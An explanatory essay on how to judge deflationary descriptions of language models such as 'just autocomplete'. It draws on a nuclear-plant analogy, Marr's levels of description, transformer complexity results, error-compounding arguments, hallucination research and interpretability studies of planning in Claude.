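When the fire in a coal plant goes out, the only heat left is what the equipment has stored. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the split atoms leave radioactive fragments that continue to decay. The Department of Energy handbook chapter *Decay Heat* (1992) puts this heat at roughly 7 per cent of the reactor's earlier power just after shutdown, about 2 per cent within an hour and 1 per cent within a day. A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would still give off about 210 megawatts of heat just after shutdown and 30 megawatts a day later.

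The heat lasts so long because the core contains hundreds of radioactive substances that decay at different rates. The short-lived ones disappear first, and the others keep the fuel hot. If all the substances had the same half-life, a fall from 7 to 2 per cent in an hour would mean that the heat halved about every 33 minutes, and practically none would remain after a day. A 2018 article in *Nuclear Technology* gives the heat as about 0.4 per cent after three days and 0.04 to 0.05 per cent after six months, which is still more than a megawatt for the same reactor.

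At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, decay heat destroyed three reactors that had already shut down. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how they shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The earthquake cut the power lines to the site, and the tsunami that followed knocked out most of the remaining electrical supply, so operators could no longer cool the reactors properly. The fuel in all three melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped into the air and sea. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

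The IAEA lists three things a plant has to do to stay safe: control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and keep radioactive material contained. At Fukushima, automatic systems stopped the chain reaction, but the operators lost the ability to cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. Someone who thought of the plant as a boiler would have considered it safe once the reaction stopped, since the "fire" was out. The comparison would also have given them no reason to worry about the pools of used fuel, which needed cooling too.

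### Waste and weapons

The description also misleads about the waste, partly by making the amount seem too large. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes nuclear power, says the US industry has produced around 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel in over 65 years, while coal plants produce over 100 million tonnes of ash every year. The ash figure looks high for today, since it would be more than a quarter of the weight of the coal burned in 2025, but the ash would still far outweigh the spent fuel even if the figure were several times too large.

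The heat and high radioactivity of spent fuel are a bigger problem than its weight. It comes out of the reactor after about five years, and the NRC's *What is Spent Nuclear Fuel?* explains that workers have to move it underwater into a storage pool. The Department of Energy's *Fast Facts on Used Nuclear Fuel* (2025) lists close to 75 storage sites in more than 30 states. Someone who had only dealt with coal ash would not expect 2,000 tonnes of waste a year to need so much care.

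The risk of nuclear weapons comes from the fuel as well. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a country can separate from the spent fuel and use in weapons. International inspectors therefore track nuclear material in most countries that have reactors, and have no such reason to visit a coal plant.

### Why the description works for some questions

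The description covers the stage that converts heat into power. Steam at a given temperature and pressure turns a turbine the same way whatever heated it, so experience with coal plants is a good guide to a nuclear plant's turbines, condensers and cooling. The description leaves out the heat source and everything that depends on whether the heat comes from burning coal or splitting uranium.

This is the second working question from the discussion of analogy: what produces the feature in the source? A coal plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity because of its steam cycle, and a nuclear plant has a steam cycle too. A coal plant cools down after shutdown because its fire has gone out, but nothing in a reactor cuts off all the heat in the same way.

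The two stages are not completely independent, because the heat source affects the temperature of the steam, and hotter steam allows a higher efficiency. Some modern coal plants convert more than 40 per cent of their heat to electricity, a level today's water-cooled reactors don't reach. The close match in efficiency therefore partly reflects the age of American coal plants.

The cost of building a plant depends on both stages. A nuclear plant needs a turbine hall, as a coal plant does, but it also needs equipment to guard against the dangers of its fuel. The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* describes a containment building with concrete and steel walls three to five feet thick, and emergency pumps that diesel generators can power if the grid fails. A cost estimate based on the steam equipment alone would omit these safety systems.

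An engineer choosing a condenser can safely think of a nuclear plant as a steam generator, but an official planning an evacuation can't. The description is true in both cases, so its truth alone isn't enough to show whether someone can rely on it. The official also can't correct it by assuming that everything about a nuclear plant is bigger than it sounds, because the description makes the danger after shutdown seem too small and the amount of fuel and waste seem too large.

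### The reply to "it's just autocomplete"

A popular reply to calling a language model autocomplete is that this is like calling a nuclear plant a steam generator. The reply is also an analogy, and it answers one particular argument well. Suppose a critic says that a chatbot can do little more than a phone keyboard because both produce text one predicted token at a time. The critic is assuming that if a system's output stage is simple, the whole system must be limited in the same way. The nuclear plant is a counterexample, because someone could know everything about its turbine and generator without learning that its fuel can melt after shutdown. The critic therefore needs another reason to think the chatbot is limited.

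But the reply doesn't show that a language model contains anything comparable to a reactor. A kettle also generates steam, using only a heating element. Someone could say that calling a phone keyboard autocomplete is like calling a nuclear plant a steam generator, and nobody would conclude that the keyboard contains something powerful. The reply applies equally well to weak and strong systems, so it can't be evidence that a particular system is strong.

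Language models vary this much too. Kelsey Piper, writing for The Argument, ran the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with invented text about a president who resigned under fire. She was also using Claude, Anthropic's model, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. Producing text token by token can't explain why only Claude could repair the game, because both models do it.

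The comparison with a nuclear plant also has a weakness. A reactor and a turbine are separate machines joined by pipes, so it is clear what the words "steam generator" leave out. A language model has no such obvious boundary, because the whole network is used to predict the next token. One reader of Piper's article made a similar objection, arguing that models are next-token predictors at every stage of training and that the later stages only shift the predictions. This fairly describes what the models output, but it doesn't explain how they arrive at their predictions.

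To find out, people have to examine the models or test what they can do. *Against LLM reductionism*, a forum post, points to evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to ours. Piper's repaired game is also evidence, but only that Claude succeeded once. The reader who objected had used Claude to add a major feature to a program and reported finding the bugs took so long that he might as well have written the whole thing by hand.

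Finding that a model has learned an algorithm or repaired a game would not show that it is dangerous in the way a reactor core is. Engineers understand decay heat and have seen the accidents it causes, so they know that a core can melt. Anyone who uses the comparison to suggest that a language model is similarly dangerous needs evidence of what could cause harm and how.

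## Arguments that a system is "just" something simple

Written out in full, the argument behind a deflationary description such as "just a token predictor" is usually:

1. A language model only predicts tokens.
2. Nothing that only predicts tokens can reason.
3. So a language model can't reason.

People also make the argument with "plan" or "discover anything new" in place of "reason". It is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But people usually state only the premise about what the model does, and leave the listener to supply the one about what token predictors can't do. The unstated premise is a bridging premise, which links a true description of a system to a limit on its abilities. Explaining again how the model works won't persuade someone who doubts that premise.

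The word "only" makes the gap hard to see because it can mean two things, and the argument sounds strong to a listener who switches between them halfway through. It can mean that the system produces its output one token at a time. The description is then true, but the bridging premise looks false, because a mathematician who can only text one letter at a time can still send a proof. "Only" can also mean that nothing happens inside the system except something shallow, such as looking up which words often follow which. The bridging premise is then plausible, but the description is a guess about the inside of the model rather than an engineering fact.

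### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Critics commit it when they argue that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because they can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflationary terms. Someone could argue in the same way that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The description is correct, but the piano produces harmony when its hammers strike certain strings together. Millière and Buckner accept such an argument only if it comes with evidence that systems of the kind described inherently lack the capacity in question.

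An older dispute about neural networks shows how a bridging premise can fail. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks lack representations built out of meaningful parts, so they can't explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Researchers later built tests of this ability, such as SCAN, in which a network learns to translate commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions and then has to handle new combinations. Early networks did badly, but many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have since reached good to perfect accuracy, helped by changes to their design or training. Fodor's defenders can reply that a successful network must be implementing symbolic rules, and Millière and Buckner agree that behaviour alone can't exclude this. But they would then be accepting that networks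 can have the ability and disputing only how they achieve it.

Low-level descriptions are sometimes what matters. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a program, now known as Blockhead, that stores a prepared answer to anything a questioner might type. Most philosophers think it would not be intelligent, however well it conversed, because it only retrieves answers. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "the model is a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. This is a much better use of a deflationary description, because a program that only retrieves stored answers should fail on questions whose answers nobody stored.

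### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums, usually by adding digits and carrying, and it can do this with cogs or with transistors.

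"Next-token prediction" describes a language model at the computational level, and "multiplying matrices on a chip" describes it near the implementation level. Neither describes the algorithm, which often determines what a system can do. Suppose one program adds two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums, while another adds digit by digit and carries. Both map pairs of numbers to sums, and both are just transistors switching on and off, but only the second could add twenty-digit numbers without an impossibly large table.

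The physicist Philip Anderson made a related point about matter in his 1972 article "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we can work out from them how large collections of particles will behave. An ammonia molecule, shaped like a shallow pyramid, turns inside out billions of times a second. A sugar molecule is larger and obeys the same laws, but it stays left-handed or right-handed practically forever. We therefore can't infer much about what a system can do from the simplicity of its parts. The article also doesn't support the claim that a larger model must gain some particular ability.

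### The symmetry test

A quick way to test a bridging premise is to apply it to something whose abilities nobody disputes. A brain, for example, is just neurons firing. The premise that nothing made of such simple operations can reason must be false, because it would mean that people can't reason.

This symmetry test refutes only very general premises. A critic can answer that reasoning depends on something people have, such as a body or the ability to keep learning throughout their lives. This answer relies on a new bridging premise, such as "nothing without a body can reason", which might be true and is specific enough to investigate.

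Refuting the premise doesn't show that a system can reason, just as the comparison with a nuclear plant doesn't show that a chatbot is powerful. The same test applies to arguments in a system's favor. For example, the fact that a language model is a neural network, as a brain is, doesn't show that it can think, because jellyfish have networks of neurons too.

### What shaped a model and how it works

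The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more detailed version of the symmetry argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He was answering readers of Kelsey Piper's article who thought that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander thinks they confuse the process that shaped the model with the way the model works. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation is thinking about the maths, not about sex or how good grades lead to a good job and eventually to children. Similarly, he argues, a model trained to predict tokens need not work by consulting odds about which token follows which.

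Alexander draws parallels at two levels. AI companies correspond to evolution, since both set up a learning process when they couldn't build in everything directly. Next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that comparing next-token prediction directly with evolution mixes these levels, but he thinks that comparison is easier to teach.

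The comparison with evolution supports his conclusion about inner workings well. Natural selection acts on results, so it can produce a mechanism that looks nothing like "reproduce" as long as it gets those results. Training works the same way here, because the penalty depends only on the model's predictions.

Alexander doesn't mention that a language model produces probabilities for the next token every time it runs, whereas a mathematician at her desk is not reproducing. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes what the model does now as well as how it was trained. This weakens the slogan in his title but doesn't affect his main point, because a system can arrive at those probabilities by any method.

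The comparison also can't show that a model thinks, since selection for survival and reproduction produced barnacles as well as mathematicians. Alexander's claim that the inside of an AI probably looks like a model of the world, "the same as yours", needs evidence from AI systems, and he cites some research on the inner workings of Claude.

Predictive coding is weaker support for Alexander's argument. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain's learning it explains. Even if the theory is right, a brain predicts sights, sounds and touches that change when the person acts, and it keeps learning throughout life. A base model learns from text that people wrote, and its parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. These differences could easily matter for an ability such as learning a job by doing it. Alexander needs predictive coding for his strongest claim, that people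 are predictors at every level at which AI is one, but not to show that a training goal is a poor guide to how a system works inside.

### Keeping the training goal in view

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends that people keep reminding themselves that language models predict text. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was". In Shanahan's view, the user is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is both the likely continuation and the correct answer. But the model also completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". A historical fact, a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel are all likely continuations, and a user who cares about the difference has to keep track of it.

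He is mainly concerned with words such as "knows" and "believes". He thinks a thing has beliefs in the full sense only if it can check them against the world and change its mind. A base model can't do this. A system that looks things up comes closer, and a robot might come closer still. He also warns that describing a model in human terms can make people underestimate it, because it may be better than people at some tasks.

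Shanahan and Alexander disagree less than you would think from their slogans. Shanahan allows that training may have discovered mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, and he finds it remarkable that predicting tokens is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen. His argument therefore doesn't depend on token predictors being unable to reason. He is mostly worried that people will trust a chatbot as they would an honest friend, while Alexander is worried that they will dismiss it.

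The training goal is also useful for guessing how a model will fail. For instance, a base model should continue a familiar falsehood as fluently as a truth. But post-training changes the goal. Shanahan says that after training on human ratings, the user is asking which likely words the raters would approve of.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020, the year before the "stochastic parrots" paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve.

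Bender and Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the people. Small talk goes well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon when all she has is some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller say it can't help her.

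The story contains a claim about meaning and a claim about capability, and the claim about capability now looks wrong. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a message like the islander's and got useless replies, but later chatbots give sensible advice about bears. One reason is that the octopus overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from a large part of the web, which includes plenty of advice from people who have met bears. Many people also learned what they know about bears by reading.

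Bender and Koller can reply that good advice from a chatbot still has meaning only for the person who reads it. That may be right, but then their claim about meaning no longer predicts any failure, so it can't be used to argue about what the system can do.

Other philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute the claim about meaning itself. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, and that text contains much information about those relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people refer to things they have never encountered. A student who knows Aristotle's name only from a book can still talk about Aristotle, because a chain of speakers and writers connects her use of the name to the man. A language model's words might be connected to the world in the same way.

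Bender and Koller also limited their argument to training on form alone. They accepted that a learner could get some access to meaning from text paired with images, or from code paired with tests of what it should return. Many current systems train on both.

### Limits that someone has proved

A deflationary argument works when somebody proves the bridging premise. The best examples come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve a problem.

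A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this design limits what the network can compute in a single pass through the layers, which produces one token. Everything it can compute in that pass falls in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer and may contain gates that take a majority vote.

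Following a shuffle is probably not in TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements, each applied to the result of the one before. As the list grows, a transformer that finds the final order in one pass must fit more dependent steps into the same few layers. If the problem lies outside TC⁰, as complexity theorists widely believe, then no transformer, whatever its size or training, can do this for lists of every length. This conclusion follows from a true description of the machine.

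But a language model can spread its work over many passes by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that it reads back before it answers. With the cups, it can write down the order after each rearrangement, so that each pass does only a little work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps an idealised transformer, depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length *n*.

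| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still only problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything that requires stepping through a fixed set of states, such as the orders of the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

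*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer with *T* intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a trained model loses without its chain. They proved that if someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the model can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth. They then trained small transformers on a problem much like the cups problem, with 60 possible answers. The models were right at every length tested when they had a chain, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Without their chains, open reasoning models' accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm,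 but shuffling its tokens did as much harm as erasing it.

So "it produces one token at a time" is a poor reason for thinking that a model can't reason in steps, because the model gets past the limit on a single pass by producing tokens and reading them back. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a longstanding critic of language models, used a closely related description in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called their reasoning "very, very primitive" because they use the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy or hard. He added that the total is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. A model that writes a longer chain for a harder question therefore uses more computation on it.

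The theorems' negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, and a model with enough layers may handle every list of rearrangements it is actually given. He and colleagues found that small transformers without a chain succeeded on short inputs, and that those with more layers succeeded on longer ones. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. The argument "Transformers can compute anything in P, so they will learn to do our accounts" therefore needs a bridging premise as much as "it's just autocomplete" does.

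### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is also mathematical. Each time a model produces a token, he says, there is some probability *e* that the token takes it outside the set of reasonable answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

This falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

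| Steps | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

In a March 2023 talk, LeCun showed a slide calling autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before, "doomed". He repeated this at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

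The formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used it to calculate the length of task that a model completes with probability *s*. The length is ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*) steps. For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps when *e* is 0.01 and 693 when it is 0.001. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

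Nobody disputes the algebra of the error-compounding formula, but its bridging premise is a set of assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, the errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman interview. Some later work still assumes what it needs to show. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem that long reasoning decays exponentially, but the theorem relies on the assumption that each step erodes the model's advantage, which is, in the paper's words, "not derived here".

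### When the error rate varies

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on 90 out of 100 tasks, but has a 10 per cent chance of making one at each step of the other 10. Its average error rate on the first step is 1 per cent. The formula predicts that it will complete 37 per cent of tasks if they are 100 steps long, but it will actually complete about 90 per cent, even if they are 1,000 steps long.

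Something similar may happen within a single text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each carried a 1 per cent risk of error and the others carried none, the chance of a correct text would be about 0.40, compared with 0.00004 if all 1,000 carried that risk, as in the original formula. That chance would still fall exponentially with length if the risky tokens stayed at 9 per cent of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that their share shrinks in longer texts, but they offer this as a hypothesis and call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation".

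Evidence from longer tasks has been hard to interpret. The research organisation METR measures how long people need for tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take people 59 minutes. If the risk were constant, it would have an 80 per cent chance on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he changed his mind, concluding that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

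Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't settle the question. As in the invented example, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk seem to decline even if it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models carried out either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models did worse on the same first steps when those steps were part of the longer task. Much of the effect came from the models having to read longer lists. For these models, *e* depended on *n*, which made long tasks harder than the simple formula would suggest.

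Sinha and colleagues found another way in which the error rate is not constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors, and this was true of larger models too. Models trained to reason before answering were much less affected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

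This tendency starts only after the first mistake, so it doesn't lower the chance of a perfect run. It matters for tasks in which a system can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

### When a system can correct its errors

Whether errors are recoverable depends partly on what counts as success. One wrong digit in a published phone number makes it useless, but a wrong line in rough working does no harm if the writer notices it. A commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued that a model that writes out its reasoning may reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

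Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and, when off track, returns with probability 0.1. In the long run it will be on track 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent, of the time. It is close to that level after 100 steps and remains there after 1,000. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that, if a task is simply right or wrong at the end, its length matters only through how well the model has learned to match the whole sequences it trained on.

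Another commenter in the forum discussion defended part of LeCun's case, arguing that a model has to learn how to recover from its mistakes and that people seldom publish their mistakes alongside the corrections. The commenter therefore expected models to stay coherent for longer in forum posts than in scientific papers, because scientists do their thinking in private. This is a reasonable worry about training on existing text, but it applies less to a model trained on problems with checkable answers, which can learn from its own failed and successful attempts.

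Recovering from errors also seems to be partly a separate skill. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that how far models got through a chain of tasks was only partly correlated with how often they recovered from errors. Some smaller models recovered well despite managing only moderately long chains. Long chains were still difficult for the best models when *LongCoT* was released. GPT 5.2 solved 9.8 per cent of its 2,500 problems, although such models can manage the individual steps.

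Software around the model can correct errors too. *LEAD* (2026) argues that although larger models make fewer errors per step, the errors still compound, so long tasks have to be split up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi into single moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system sampled several answers and accepted one once it was *k* votes ahead of every alternative. It also discarded badly formatted answers, which tended to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

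If a model gives the right move with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99, a single unchecked run has almost no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, so the whole run succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99 per cent, even though the model is still predicting tokens and still gets one answer in a hundred wrong.

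Voting helps only if the wrong answers vary from one sample to the next. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a step, more votes make the system more likely to choose it. Someone also has to divide the task into small steps whose answers the software can compare. This is easy for a puzzle with fixed rules and much harder for something like planning a company's next product.

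## The autocomplete description checked against evidence

Theorems about idealised networks can't establish what trained models actually do, so "a language model is autocomplete" also has to be tested by experiment. An experiment can test the description only if the description rules something out. Someone who took it seriously, and who knew how a phone keyboard behaves, would expect a language model to:

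1. do better when the right answer is common-looking text
2. state falsehoods as fluently as truths
3. continue an instruction instead of following it
4. choose each word without regard to later ones
5. gain no new abilities from post-training
6. produce nothing that people haven't more or less written already

The expectations about common-looking answers and fluent falsehoods come from how developers train a base model. The others come mostly from the comparison with a phone keyboard, and they have been much less accurate.

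### Right answers that look unlikely

Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It remembers places better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried food. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in the same way about language models, using the task of predicting internet text to work out what models would do well. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer was probable text. They expected the probability of the question to have a weaker effect.

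They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Such tasks have one right answer, which doesn't depend on how often it appears on the internet. GPT-4's accuracy still varied a great deal. The counting figures below come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a later discussion of the same work.

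| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | the answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a cipher | the question | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's mistakes also looked like those of a text predictor. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. Given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but has little to do with the message.

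Bayes' theorem suggests why this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is counting a list of 29 letters. Its reading of the list favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but "30" is ten times as common as "29" in text. The odds are then 2 × 1/10, or five to one against the right answer. If the model could count well enough to favour 29 by a thousand to one, the odds would be a hundred to one in favour of the right answer, and it would hardly matter that "30" is more common. So the effect should be largest on tasks that a model does badly.

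McCoy and his co-authors chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to struggle, so their figures don't estimate how often it was wrong in ordinary use. But they had derived their predictions from the training goal, so their results are the best evidence that the autocomplete description can be useful. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a clever student would not have expected it to count to 30 much better than to 29.

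In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did far better on the rare versions than earlier models had. For example, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100 per cent of the time when using the first letter.

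o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable, a gap about as wide as GPT-4's. It also tended to write more tokens before reaching an improbable answer. Near-perfect scores may have hidden some of the effect, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On less probable messages, it also did better with the 13-place cipher than with the 12-place one.

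Both models are now old, so these percentages are little evidence of how current ones perform. McCoy and his co-authors suggested adding a component that doesn't involve probabilities, such as one that runs Python code, and many deployed systems now include such a component. A short program that shifts letters by 12 places is as accurate as one that shifts them by 13. The autocomplete description is still a good guide to what to test in a new system, such as an unusual version of a familiar task or a question whose right answer looks odd.

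### Why models state falsehoods

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can only guess it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that we should expect some factual errors from a base model whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things occur. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Ecologists use similar reasoning when they take the number of species a survey recorded only once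 and estimate how many it missed.

So far this supports the autocomplete description, since a program that learns to produce plausible text will produce plausible birthdays. But Kalai and his co-authors also argued that the problem survives post-training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that abstains when uncertain.

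They proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being correct, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure should decline to answer.

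OpenAI's summary of the research compares two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 52 per cent. Ordinary scoring puts the older model slightly ahead, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

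Both models produce text token by token, so that can't explain the difference between them. The autocomplete description is a good reason to check a chatbot's facts, but it doesn't justify thinking that the chatbot's makers can't reduce its errors. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a system could avoid errors by answering only from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know", though few people would want to use it for anything the database doesn't cover.

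### Planning a rhyme and fitting a line

A phone keyboard suggests a word without working out how the sentence will end. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic expected Claude to write verse the same way, choosing words one by one and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. They used it to identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and to trace how those features affected each other.

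Researchers gave a language model a first line of verse that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These interventions are stronger evidence of planning than the activity alone, because they changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one.

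A second Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), looked at text that breaks into lines of a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to track the number of characters already in the line and determine the line width and whether the next word will fit. Counting characters is awkward for a model because it receives tokens of different lengths instead of single characters. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the running count as a position along a curved path in its internal activity. Parts of the network compared that position with the line width to estimate the remaining space, and others combined the estimate with the length of the likely next word.

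The line-break task is literally next-token prediction, since the token to predict is the line break. So the training goal doesn't rule out counting or planning. It can even encourage them, because a model that represents a likely rhyme in advance can better predict the words that lead up to it.

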